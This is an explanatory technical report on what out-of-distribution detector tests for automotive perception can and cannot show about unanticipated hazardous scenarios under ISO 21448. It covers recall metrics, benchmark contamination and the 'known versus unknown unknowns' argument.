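# Why out-of-distribution detector validation measures only known unknowns

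## Novelty detectors and the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input to a machine-learning system and flags the input as unlike the system's training data when the score passes a threshold. Perception software turns camera, radar or lidar signals into a list of objects. Engineers add OOD detectors to this software because a neural network will produce an answer for any image, even one of something absent from its training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and all others are called outliers.

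Developers judge a detector largely by its recall, the share of outliers that it flags. To measure recall, someone has to choose a collection of outliers. Car makers also have to deal with situations that nobody chose or imagined. The dangerous ones are called unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448, the international standard on road vehicles that can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. It is far from obvious how much a detector's score on chosen outliers reveals about these scenarios.

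### A braking system with a detector

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, in unusual detail. It runs only in a simulator, on rural roads with a single object in view, and they warn against ever putting it in a real car. A radar tracks objects ahead. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. If so, the car brakes as hard as it can.

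The system can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake for a "ghost", an object that the network mistakes for a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues rate the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it. So they require the system to reject input that does not resemble the training data, which the detector is meant to do.

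Their detector is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together to copy an image through a bottleneck. The encoder compresses the image to about a thirtieth of its size. The decoder tries to rebuild the original from what is left. Both practise on the system's training images, so they become good at copying images of that kind, and the copy of an unfamiliar image tends to come out worse. The score is the mean squared error between the image and its copy:

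s(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the i-th of the n pixel values in the image and x′ᵢ is the corresponding value in the copy. SMIRK flags the image when s(x) exceeds 0.004.

The standard way to set such a threshold uses no outliers. The developer scores in-distribution images that the detector did not train on and sets the threshold so that only a small share of them, often 5%, score above it. SMIRK's developers instead used validation data that contained outliers, and chose roughly the threshold at which the number of rejected images equals the number of outliers in the set. Their threshold therefore depends on how many outliers they included. If the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar images overlap, doubling the outliers in the validation set would lower the threshold, even if conditions on the road stayed the same.

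A detector's flag is useful only if it triggers a response. ISO (2022) calls the response a fallback when the driver or the automation acts after detecting, for example, that the system has reached its limits. When a highly automated car cannot finish its trip, the fallback may bring it to a state that reduces the risk. SMIRK responds much more simply, by not braking for the flagged object and leaving the driver to act. Under its policy of "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", it keeps treating the object as an anomaly whatever later frames contain. The detector is applied only to objects at least ten metres away because its results on close-up images were highly unreliable.

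With that design, each kind of detector error contributes to one of the two hazards. If the detector fails to flag an unfamiliar object, the car may brake for an obstacle that isn't there. If it flags a real pedestrian, the car will not brake for her.

### Recall, false alarms, AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 ordinary road images and 200 outliers. At the chosen threshold, the detector flags 50 of the ordinary images, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 170 of the outliers, a recall of 85%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so a recall figure means very little without its false-alarm rate.

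Researchers therefore like summary figures that do not depend on one threshold, most commonly AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a random outlier gets a more abnormal score than a random in-distribution input, so random guessing gives 50%. The example has 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 pairs of one ordinary image and one outlier. If the outlier has the more abnormal score in 188,000 of them, the AUROC is 94%.

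FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%. The developer has to lower the threshold to catch 190 of the 200 outliers. If 180 of the 1,000 ordinary images then lie above it, FPR95 is 18%. Many papers use the opposite convention. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the in-distribution inputs, and report the share of outliers it also accepts. In the example that is 30 out of 200, or 15%. The same detector and data can therefore have two different FPR95 values, so a reader comparing papers has to check which convention each one follows.

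What counts as a good false-alarm rate depends on the vehicle. At ten frames per second, a detector that falsely flags 5% of all frames raises an alarm every two seconds on average. SMIRK's policy of never revising a flag would make this worse. If the detector falsely flagged 5% of the images of a real pedestrian, independently from frame to frame, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false flag in ten frames, and the car would then ignore her permanently. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true chance would be lower, but still higher than the 5% for a single frame.

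Replacing the 200 outliers with 200 others can change the same detector's recall, AUROC and FPR95. Only the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold does not depend on which outliers are used.

### Where the outliers come from

A surrogate outlier set is a collection of outliers that developers or benchmark authors choose to stand in for the novel inputs a system will meet in operation. Some developers also train the detector on such a set, a technique called outlier exposure.

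The easiest way to get outliers is to use another public dataset. For example, a researcher trains a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and uses photographs of house numbers from SVHN as the outliers. This needs hardly any labelling, though if the second dataset is broader, someone must remove pictures that show one of the training classes. The two datasets also differ in camera, resolution and framing, so a detector can score well by picking up those differences and still fail on a strange object in front of the usual camera.

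Held-out classes remove that difference. The researcher trains on, say, seven of a dataset's ten classes and uses the other three as outliers, so all the data comes from the same source. The outliers are then classes that the dataset's makers already considered worth collecting.

Synthetic objects give more control. An engineer who renders an object into a scene, or cuts it out of one photograph and pastes it into another, can vary its size, position and speed. SMIRK's tests for ghost braking use a sphere, a cube, a cone and a pyramid. Combining these shapes with different starting points, distances and speeds gives 324 combinations, from which Borg and colleagues selected 13 scenarios that cover every pair of values. They ran each scenario as specified and again with the numerical values randomly varied by up to 10%. They mention an animal as a possible ghost but did not include one, because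 the simulator offered limited options for anything other than pedestrians. One of the lessons they report is that synthetic data particularly limits the validity of the negative examples.

Corrupted images are ordinary images with added noise, blur or artificial fog. Researchers can increase the corruption gradually, but it is not always clear whether the detector should flag the resulting images. If the network still recognises a pedestrian well in light fog, flagging the image does more harm than good.

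### Known and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is a kind of outlier that the detector's developers or testers thought of and could include in a test, while an unknown unknown is a kind they did not think of before it occurred. SMIRK's pyramid is therefore a known unknown, even if it is unlike anything the pedestrian-recognition network was trained on. The distinction depends on what people had thought of at a given time. ISO likewise describes gaps in a specification as "either known or unknown at a given point in the system lifecycle".

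The number of scenarios counted as unknown unknowns also depends on how finely testers divide the world into categories, and broader categories lower the count. A tester who included deer might claim to have covered animals, and count a kangaroo as a known unknown. An engineer who knows that kangaroos hop, and that hopping can cause errors in distance estimates, might disagree.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) draws the line between known and unknown differently. Its example of "unsafe-unknown" situations is samples outside the training distribution. Its example of "unsafe-known" situations is samples outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the manufacturer specified the system. In that usage, a lorry lying on its side is unknown if the training images contain no such lorry, even if the test team has many images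 of one. Recall measured on the team's images is evidence about a known unknown as this report uses the term, although under the paper's usage it would look like evidence about the unknown.

### What ISO 21448 requires

Most safety standards for electronics deal with faults, such as a broken sensor or a bug in the code. ISO 26262 does this for road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even when they work as designed. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies.

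ISO 21448 defines a functional insufficiency as a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off the system's reaction, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification, and the insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy of perception.

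According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), hazardous behaviour leads to a hazardous event only if the scenario also contains conditions in which the behaviour can hurt somebody. For example, ghost braking leads to a hazardous event if a lorry is close behind.

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) quotes ISO 21448's definition of hazardous scenarios as scenarios "causing hazardous behavior", but the standard never defines hazardous behaviour itself, according to *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on hazard analysis. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes further ambiguities in the related terms. Two companies could therefore classify the same scenario differently in good faith.

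The standard divides all scenarios within a system's use cases into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Its forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), used the words "safe" and "unsafe". The 2021 draft used "hazardous" instead of "unsafe".

| Area | 2019 specification | 2022 edition | Example for a pedestrian-braking system |
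|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known safe | Known, not hazardous | A pedestrian crosses by daylight and the car brakes |
| 2 | Known unsafe | Known, hazardous | The developers know that the network takes one type of bollard for a pedestrian |
| 3 | Unknown unsafe | Unknown, hazardous | An object that nobody listed makes the car brake in front of a lorry |
| 4 | Unknown safe | Unknown, not hazardous | An object that nobody listed, which the car handles correctly |

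The example for Area 3 has to stay vague. Anyone who filled in the object would have moved the scenario to Area 2.

In the 2019 specification, every hazardous scenario that testing uncovers should move from Area 3 to Area 2. The developers should then improve the function or restrict its use until the scenario belongs in Area 1. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes these two steps as hazard identification and hazard mitigation.

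A novelty detector promises a shortcut. If it flags an object that nobody anticipated, and the fallback is safe, the car does not behave hazardously. The scenario then belongs in Area 4 and no longer in Area 3, without anyone having discovered it. This is why the detector is attractive to safety engineers, and also why its effect is so hard to check, since the scenarios in which it matters most are by definition not on any test list. (The 2019 specification mentions Area 4 only for completeness and makes no further use of it.)

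Even a perfect detector would not remove every scenario from Area 3, because being unfamiliar to the network, unknown to the developers and hazardous on the road are properties that only partly overlap. The road sign in the standard's example may be of a type that is common in the training data, and the mistake may come from a combination of an ordinary sign and an ordinary bend that nobody had considered. Such an input need not look abnormal. Many novel inputs, such as a new advertisement on the side of a bus, are harmless, and every flag on one of them has a downside.

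### When Area 3 is small enough

Under the 2019 specification, developers should minimise Area 3 as far as they can "with an acceptable level of effort". The 2022 edition ties the aim to risk, in a clause on the four areas quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024). For Area 2, developers evaluate whether the risk is acceptable and modify the function until known hazardous scenarios are improbable enough. For Area 3, they must use an adequate verification and validation strategy to reduce the probability that unknown scenarios cause hazardous behaviour until it meets an acceptable criterion. The end product is an argument that "the residual risk caused by these scenarios is sufficiently low".

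In the same clause, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it and has no fixed relation to their risk, so shrinking an area does not necessarily reduce risk proportionally. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so one unknown scenario that occurs every week can carry more risk than a thousand that each occur once in a century.

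Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures, and the developer compares it with an acceptance criterion. ISO's example is one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours, is a value that helps show that the criterion is met. The standard leaves the choice of X and Y to the developer. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, it suggests sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk, but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are.

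*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes a more basic criticism, that the standard assumes developers can write sufficiently complete specifications before deployment. This is a strong assumption for a vehicle that will encounter situations its developers never considered. The 2022 edition weakens it by adding a clause on the operation phase, which includes monitoring vehicles in the field.

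### Editions of the standard

The text of ISO 21448 has changed enough that the date of a quotation matters. ISO published the first version in January 2019 as a Publicly Available Specification, which has less standing than a full standard. It mainly covered driver assistance. Voting on the full draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), ran from January to April of that year. The draft's clause titles use the terms "known hazardous scenarios (Area 2)" and "unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3)". ISO published the first edition of the full standard, which covers all levels of driving automation, in June 2022 and withdrew the 2019 specification at the end of that month. In December 2022, DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), a methodological document from the French transport administration, still used the older term "unknown unsafe".

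ISO lists the 2022 text as due for revision and has registered a project to replace it with a second edition. The project keeps the title, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, and reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. Its published scope is so far the same as in 2022. Working drafts usually change substantially before publication, so for now developers have to satisfy the 2022 edition.

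### The question for a detector

Suppose a manufacturer adds a novelty detector to its pedestrian-braking system and tests it on 1,000 outliers: animals, debris, geometric shapes and pictures from other datasets. The detector flags 970 of them, a recall of 97%, at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The engineers would like to use this figure in their argument about Area 3, where the acceptance criterion is a number of accidents per kilometre in scenarios that nobody listed in advance. But the 97% was measured only on outliers that someone had listed, so it doesn't measure how well the detector would recognise the others.

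## What a measured recall estimates

The engineers' 97% depends on the detector and also on the 1,000 outliers they showed it. A little notation keeps the two apart. Let Q stand for a population of outliers, meaning a range of possible inputs together with how often each one occurs. The recall on Q is

R_Q = P(s(x) > t), where x is a random draw from Q

Here t is the threshold for the score s(x). R_Q is also an expected value, the average over the whole population Q of a variable that is 1 for flagged inputs and 0 for all others. Like an average height, a detector's recall is defined only for a specified population.

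Two populations matter for the braking system. S is the population that the surrogate outlier set represents, which includes animals, debris, geometric shapes and pictures from other datasets. U is the population of novel inputs that the car will meet in operation, weighted by how often each kind occurs. The test estimates R_S, but the argument about Area 3 depends on R_U, or more exactly on the recall for the members of U that could lead to an accident.

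### The interval around 970 out of 1,000

If the 1,000 outliers are independent random draws from S, the number of flags follows a binomial distribution. The standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000), or about 0.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side of the measured 97%, so R_S probably lies between about 96% and 98%.

The 1,000 results may not be independent. If the images are 20 frames each of 50 objects, and the detector tends to flag either all the frames of an object or none, the test has closer to 50 independent results than 1,000, and the interval widens to about 88% to 99%. Testing more objects would narrow it. Either way, the interval covers only the random variation from sampling S, and recall on a different population can be very different.

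In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) show that a detector can have very different recall figures, all correct, depending on which outliers it is tested on. They photographed small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine, trained networks to classify certain foods, such as twelve varieties of wheat, and tested 22 methods for detecting everything else. The best method, GRAM, uses activations inside the network. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its recall averaged 64% on other foods, 80% on non-food such as glass and stones, and practically 100% on pictures from unrelated public datasets.

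Recall can also vary widely within a population, which the average doesn't show. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports tests of detectors for ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on 64 classes outside it. The best detector missed 27.5% of the outliers, averaged over the classes, but 84% of the doughnuts, which the network tended to classify as bagels, and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals. The paper recommends publishing the results for every class, so that readers can look up the kinds of outlier they care about.

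The same could be true of the 970. Suppose the set holds 250 outliers of each of its four kinds, and the detector flags all of them except 30 pieces of debris. Its recall on debris is 88%. If debris makes up 80% of the outliers on the road and the other three kinds the rest, overall recall there is 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 90%. The testers in this example knew about every kind of outlier on the road and got only the proportions wrong. If they learn the right proportions, they can correct the figure without another test.

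### The total variation bound

The gap between R_S and R_U can be no larger than a standard measure of how much two populations differ. The total variation distance TV(S, U) is the largest difference between the probabilities that S and U give to the same set of inputs:

TV(S, U) = max |S(A) − U(A)|, over all sets A of inputs

With its threshold fixed, a detector divides all possible inputs into those it flags and those it does not. Call the flagged set F. By definition R_S = S(F) and R_U = U(F). Since F is one of the sets that the maximum runs over,

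|R_S − R_U| ≤ TV(S, U)

Suppose S is half animals and half debris, while U is 30% animals, 30% debris and 40% things that the test did not include. The animals and debris look the same in both. No set of inputs separates the two populations better than the untested things, which have probability 0 under S and 0.4 under U, so the distance is 0.4. A recall of 97% in the test then guarantees a recall of at least 57% on the road.

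If S and U do not overlap, the distance is 1, and the bound allows the two recalls to differ by up to 100 percentage points, as any two percentages can. Although nobody would build one on purpose, a detector that flags every input in S and nothing else would have a recall of 100% on S and 0% on U, so no proof could tighten the bound.

For raw images the distance is usually close to 1 anyway. If the test pictures come from the internet and the car's pictures come from its own camera, compression artifacts may be enough to tell them apart. Replacing S and U with the distributions of the detector's scores on them makes the bound tighter, because two different images can have the same score. The derivation still works because the flag depends only on the score. But comparing the score distributions requires a sample from U, and with such a sample the engineers could measure R_U directly.

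### If 60% of the novelty resembles the test set

Engineers may well believe that their outliers cover a good part of what the car will meet. Suppose they are right about 60% of it, in the sense that the detector has the same recall on that part as on S, and know nothing about the remaining 40%, which we can call V. Then

R_U = 0.6 × R_S + 0.4 × R_V

With R_S at 97%, the first term contributes 58.2 percentage points. The second contributes between 0 points, if the detector misses all of V, and 40 points, if it catches all of it. Overall recall is therefore between about 58% and 98%. Including the sampling error in R_S moves each end of that range by less than one point.

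A larger test barely narrows the range for R_U. If the engineers collect 100,000 outliers from S and the detector again flags 97%, the interval for R_S shrinks from about two percentage points to 0.2, but the range for R_U shrinks only from about 41 points to 40. Almost all of that width comes from the share of novelty they know nothing about, so they can narrow it much only by learning something about V.

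The 60% is a guess. To estimate it, engineers need a sample from operation, which is a separate statistical problem, and it may not be clear what they would be sampling. Bitterwolf and colleagues write that there is no way to sample randomly from the concepts that might occur at test time, and that a "true" population of outliers may not meaningfully exist. This is a serious difficulty for an image classifier to which anyone can upload anything. U is better defined for a car that drives on specified roads for a year, because the car meets a definite collection of objects, although U changes as new vehicles and products reach the road.

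### Why false alarms are easier to measure

The false-alarm rate is also a probability over a population, that of in-distribution inputs, and the bound applies to it too. A rate measured in summer may be wrong for winter. But developers can collect in-distribution inputs, because these are the inputs they are building the system for, and practically every frame from a test drive is one. Outliers are far rarer. If one frame in a million shows a novel object, a car recording ten frames per second has to drive nonstop for about three years to collect 1,000 such frames.

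The two errors also differ in what they leave in the log. When the detector flags an ordinary frame, the log records an alarm and an engineer can look at the picture. When it misses an outlier, the log looks the same as on any other day, unless something else goes wrong.

More data therefore does help with false alarms. Krumpl and colleagues argue that rejecting 5% of good inputs is usually unacceptable in practice, and they also report results at 1%. With 1,000 ordinary images, a threshold at 1% is set by the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.8%. Recording more ordinary images narrows that range, and their largest task has about 97,000 for testing. However, moving from 5% to 1% lowers GRAM's recall from 64% to 45% on other foods and from 80% to 63% on non-food.

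### Known objects among the outliers

On many public test sets, some of the "outliers" show things the network was trained to recognise, so it is wrong to count all 970 flags as correct and all 30 misses as errors, as we have so far.

In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets for ImageNet-1K and searched them by eye for objects from its 1,000 classes. Leaving aside unclear cases, they found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, a set of scenes, and in 57.0% of those from Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi. The cleanest set was a collection of plant images from the nature website iNaturalist, where they found such objects in 2.5% of the images.

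Some of the overlap was in the labels. Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fall under ImageNet's "mushroom". In other cases the overlap came from objects that the label did not mention. A photograph of the sky contained an aeroplane, and many pictures in the texture class "striped" showed zebras.

This kind of contamination makes recall look too low. If a share c of the test images shows known objects, and the detector flags these at a rate a, then

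measured recall = (1 − c) × true recall + c × a

A perfect detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% would score only about 43% on Places, assuming it treats the known objects there like any others. The contamination also distorts comparisons between networks, since one that is good at spotting a known object in the background has more correct decisions counted as errors. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the miss rate fell by 25.6 percentage points for a simple detector based on the network's confidence, and by 33.2 points for one that measures how far an image lies from the training classes in the network's internal representation.

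An error that understates recall can still hide a safety problem. If 100 of the engineers' 1,000 outliers turned out to contain pedestrians, at most 900 of the 970 flags could be on real outliers. The detector must then have flagged at least 70 of the pedestrians, and a car that follows SMIRK's rule would not brake for them.

Careful labelling removes many of these cases, but not all. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, spent 20 hours choosing 637 outlier classes by hand and another six reviewing the images. They had to drop pairs such as violin and viola, which people confuse in photographs. They also describe a network trained to tell dogs from vehicles. It may have learned to tell animals from vehicles instead, in which case it is unclear whether a cat is an outlier. A person in a mascot costume raises the same problem for a pedestrian-braking system, so somebody has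 to define before the test whether flagging that person counts as a success.

Yang and colleagues also found an error in the opposite direction. They sorted two sets of images, one with new classes and one with known classes in an unfamiliar style, by their distance from ImageNet-1K. At equal distances, newer detection methods were better at flagging the unfamiliar style than the new classes. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich did not change the network's prediction, but two of the detectors scored the image as much more abnormal. This supports the earlier concern that recall can look too high on outliers borrowed from another dataset.

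### Objects that never reach the detector

Perception software for cars usually has to find objects before it can classify them. An object-detection network draws boxes around what it recognises, and the OOD detector scores each box. If the network draws no box around an unfamiliar object, the OOD detector cannot flag it.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) audits the benchmark that researchers commonly use for this task. The benchmark runs networks trained on Pascal-VOC (20 everyday classes) or BDD100k (a driving dataset) on "outlier" images from two other collections. It assumes that these images contain no known class, so it counts every box a network draws in them as a mistake. Montoya and colleagues found 106 images with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables, both Pascal-VOC classes. They give no percentages, so it is hard to say how much these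 images distorted published scores.

Missing boxes are probably the more serious problem for a car. A standard network trained on BDD100k drew no box in 59% of the images from one outlier collection, and the AUROC excludes those images. When the network does draw a box, it may be in the wrong place. In one picture, the network misses the camels, and the score depends on a box wrongly labelled as a car.

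When Montoya and colleagues checked the boxes against the labelled objects instead, the methods correctly identified about 14% of the unknown objects that resembled the training classes and about 3% to 9% of the least similar ones, depending on the type of method. On the same least similar images, one method had an AUROC of over 96%. The two results are compatible because AUROC is calculated only from the boxes the network draws. If a network draws boxes around 200 of 1,000 unknown objects and the detector flags 194 of those boxes, its recall is 97% on boxes and 19.4% on objects.

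The low figures may understate how many unknown objects a method can find. They depend on the network's confidence threshold for drawing a box, and lowering it would give the OOD detector more candidates. Some unknown objects in the images also have no label, so a method gets no credit for finding them. Even so, an engineer could not use the 97% figure without knowing whether it refers to boxes or to objects.

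### Leaked classes and pretraining

The errors above came from the test images or from how researchers counted them, but the detector's training data can also cause errors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector that had an AUROC of 32.6% on a benchmark of scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The supposed outliers were memos, but the detector's normal training data also included memos. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

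He turned this into a test for other benchmarks. The test compares a simple classifier, which is given labels showing which images are outliers, with ordinary detectors, which are not. If the classifier separates the outliers almost perfectly and the detectors do badly, the class has probably leaked. The test caught 18 of 20 leaks he created deliberately and raised one false alarm on 32 clean set-ups, though all 52 cases used the same four networks.

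Balachandran's July 2026 preprint then applied the test to 24 standard pairs of training and outlier datasets. The test was positive for one pair, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, which he considers a false positive because the two datasets are so hard to tell apart. This is good evidence that the usual small-image benchmarks do not have this particular leak. He did not test any benchmarks at the scale of ImageNet.

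A negative result does not show that the outliers are clean in the sense of Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023). One of the pairs that passed uses STL-10 as the outlier set for CIFAR-10, but the two datasets share nine of their ten classes, so most of those outliers count as in-distribution by that standard.

Pretraining may also inflate measured recall. Many networks first learn from a very large image collection and only then from the developer's own data. Krumpl and colleagues point out that the images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, a collection often used for pretraining, so a network may have seen similar pictures before the test. They did not measure whether this raises recall, and the existing measurement suggests otherwise. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared outlier classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k with classes that do not, and found that pretraining did not help noticeably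 more with the overlapping ones. It did help a great deal overall, cutting the average miss rate for one type of network from 60.0% to 27.5%. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from better general features, at least on the 64 classes they tested.

Krumpl and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments by using networks without pretraining. They also took the food and non-food pictures themselves. People who had not worked on the dataset inspected 63,936 of these pictures and found unexpected objects in 25. Contamination is therefore very unlikely to explain GRAM's 64% recall on other foods.

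## The charge of circularity, premise by premise

With a clean test set, the engineers have a trustworthy estimate of R_S, the recall on outliers like the ones they collected. A sceptic could still object that no such test can tell them anything about novelty nobody anticipated. Written out in steps, the objection is:

1. The claim that the engineers want to support concerns types of outlier that nobody anticipated.
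2. Somebody chose or generated every item in the test set, so somebody anticipated its type.
3. A test result supports claims only about the population sampled, or about another population that a justified assumption links to it.
4. The test cannot itself justify that assumption.
5. Therefore the test supports no claim about unanticipated types.

The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. Premise 4 rules out only the test itself as a source for the linking assumption. If the engineers can justify the assumption another way, for example from how the detector works, the test and the assumption together support a claim about unanticipated types. The premises show only that the test doesn't support such a claim on its own, which is still enough to defeat a safety argument based solely on the 97%.

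Evidence bears on some premises more than others. Premise 3 is a rule about evidence, so no experiment could refute it. Readers can check Premise 1 by looking up what ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to show. Premise 2 combines a truism about test sets with a claim about what people had in mind, and that claim can be false for particular items. Premise 4 is mostly a matter of logic, but researchers can measure how well a detector's results carry over from one type of outlier to another.

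### Three senses of "unknown"

The argument is persuasive partly because the word "unknown" has at least three senses. An outlier may be unlike anything in the data used to train and tune the detector. The detector's developers may not have anticipated it. Or nobody may have conceived of it.

Machine-learning papers usually use the first sense, unknown to the model. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), researchers who build classifiers that can reject unfamiliar classes use "unknown unknown classes" for any test category outside the training categories. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, count pictures from CIFAR-100 and SVHN as unknown inputs, though both are well-known public datasets. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) likewise equates outliers the detector has not seen with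 "unknown unknowns". A house number from SVHN is unknown in this sense to a network trained on animals and vehicles, but the researcher who downloaded the picture knew what it was.

Some strong statements about the unknown are true only because of such definitions. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) defines unknown unknown classes as those unseen during training and adds that nobody can train a system to detect them. Under this definition, nobody can train on examples of an unknown unknown class, because a class used in training is no longer unseen. But a detector trained on other data may still flag such a class.

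*A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines unknown unknowns partly by the model's own mistakes. Known unknowns are unfamiliar inputs that the model cannot predict confidently, while unknown unknowns come from unexplored classes for which its predictions are generally overconfident and false. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore do badly on unknown unknowns almost by definition, and most of the outliers it caught would count as known unknowns.

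A car maker's problem is mainly with unknowns in the second sense, and an object can be unknown in that sense but not the first, or the reverse. When a researcher withholds a class from training, it is new to the detector, but the researcher has anticipated it. A network pretrained on millions of web pictures may have been trained on plenty of capybaras even if nobody on the braking team ever thought of one. Objects unknown in the third sense are probably rare on roads, where most things are manufactured products or named species. Combinations of familiar things that nobody has conceived of must be far more common.

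### Test items that nobody anticipated

Suppose a capybara walks onto a road in southern Brazil in front of a car whose developers, in Germany, did not have it on their hazard list. Zoologists and local drivers know the animal well. The 2022 edition of the ISO standard has a similar example, in which the system cannot appropriately process an uncommon road sign because it is missing from the specification, although the authority that put up the sign presumably knows what it means.

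This case exposes an ambiguity in who "somebody" is. If it can be anyone in the world, premise 2 is safest, but premise 1 then covers only things that nobody in the world anticipated, and most of what surprises a manufacturer has been anticipated by someone. If both premises are about the developers, premise 1 describes the manufacturer's problem well, but premise 2 is false of any test item that came from someone with different experience. For example, a Brazilian driver could add a capybara to the test set even if the developers had never thought of one. Tests with outliers chosen by a third party rely on this possibility.

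A random scene generator that combines 200 objects with 50 surface textures, 20 poses and 30 backgrounds can produce six million scenes, and its author will have imagined very few of them. ISO's 2019 specification includes randomised input tests among its methods for evaluating residual risk, with altered image patches and false radar targets as examples. ISO 34502, a separate standard on scenario-based testing (ISO, 2022), has an annex on constrained random testing to identify unknown critical scenarios.

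Whether a generated scene is of an unanticipated type depends, as with the kangaroo, on how finely one describes it. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents write scene layouts, which then run in a simulator. If the navigation software violates a safety limit, the layout counts as an Area 3 scenario, and engineers can convert it to Area 2. But the agents can work from prompts with rules such as "don't go near tables". A layout in which the vehicle gets too close to a table may be new, but whoever wrote the prompt had anticipated that type of hazard.

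More elaborate generators have the same limit. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) replaces arbitrarily chosen datasets with samples generated under constraints that mimic the researchers' own notion of out-of-distribution. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) starts from a model of how outliers can vary, for example in the eye and fur colours of cats, and searches it for the outlier that the detector most confidently accepts as normal. The search can find failures that a fixed dataset would miss, but only within that model. Because it looks for the worst case, its result does not estimate recall.

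Generators therefore show that premise 2 is not always true. The sceptic can still appeal to premise 3, because the surprising scenes are a sample from the generator. Nobody knows how their frequencies compare with those on the road, and a generator with only solid objects will never produce smoke.

In a shorter version of the argument, anything a team tests becomes known to the team, so no test can be about the unknown. By the same reasoning, the cards turned over from a shuffled deck would be no evidence about the rest, but they are. Whether a test item provides evidence about the unknown depends on whether the developers had anticipated it when they froze the detector, and on how it came to be in the test. If they retrain the detector on a capybara from the test, flagging the next capybara is no longer evidence about novelty.

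### Claims about rates

A manufacturer does not have to prove anything about capybaras in particular. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* quotes ISO 21448's aim as a sufficiently small "likelihood of encountering an unknown scenario leading to hazardous behaviour". This likelihood is a total across all such scenarios, and people can often estimate a total without knowing its parts. For example, the managers of a large hospital can predict roughly how many patients will arrive next year with a condition the staff have never treated.

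The best reply to premise 1 is that types nobody anticipated may be rare. If they make up only 2% of the novelty on the road, and recall on the rest is 97%, overall recall is between about 95% and 97% whatever the detector does with the 2%. The engineers could then leave those types out of their claim about the detector and count the possible misses as residual risk.

But they would need evidence for the 2%, and an outlier test provides none. Random samples of driving might provide some. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns about a heavy-tailed distribution of triggering events, in which very many types are each rare but together account for a substantial share. Discovering enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may then be too expensive, even if all the evidence from known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough to deploy. In that case the 2% could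 easily be 40%. Engineers who install the detector mainly to protect against types nobody listed, as SOTIF engineers have reason to, need to know its recall on those types.

### The extrapolator's circle

Premise 3 is hard to reject, but it leaves open how much justification the linking assumption needs. A manufacturer tests a car's brakes on a few roads and sells the car for use on thousands of others. The engineers assume the other roads have similar surfaces, and nobody objects, because people know a good deal about tyres and asphalt. If premise 3 required more justification than that, it would rule out practically all testing.

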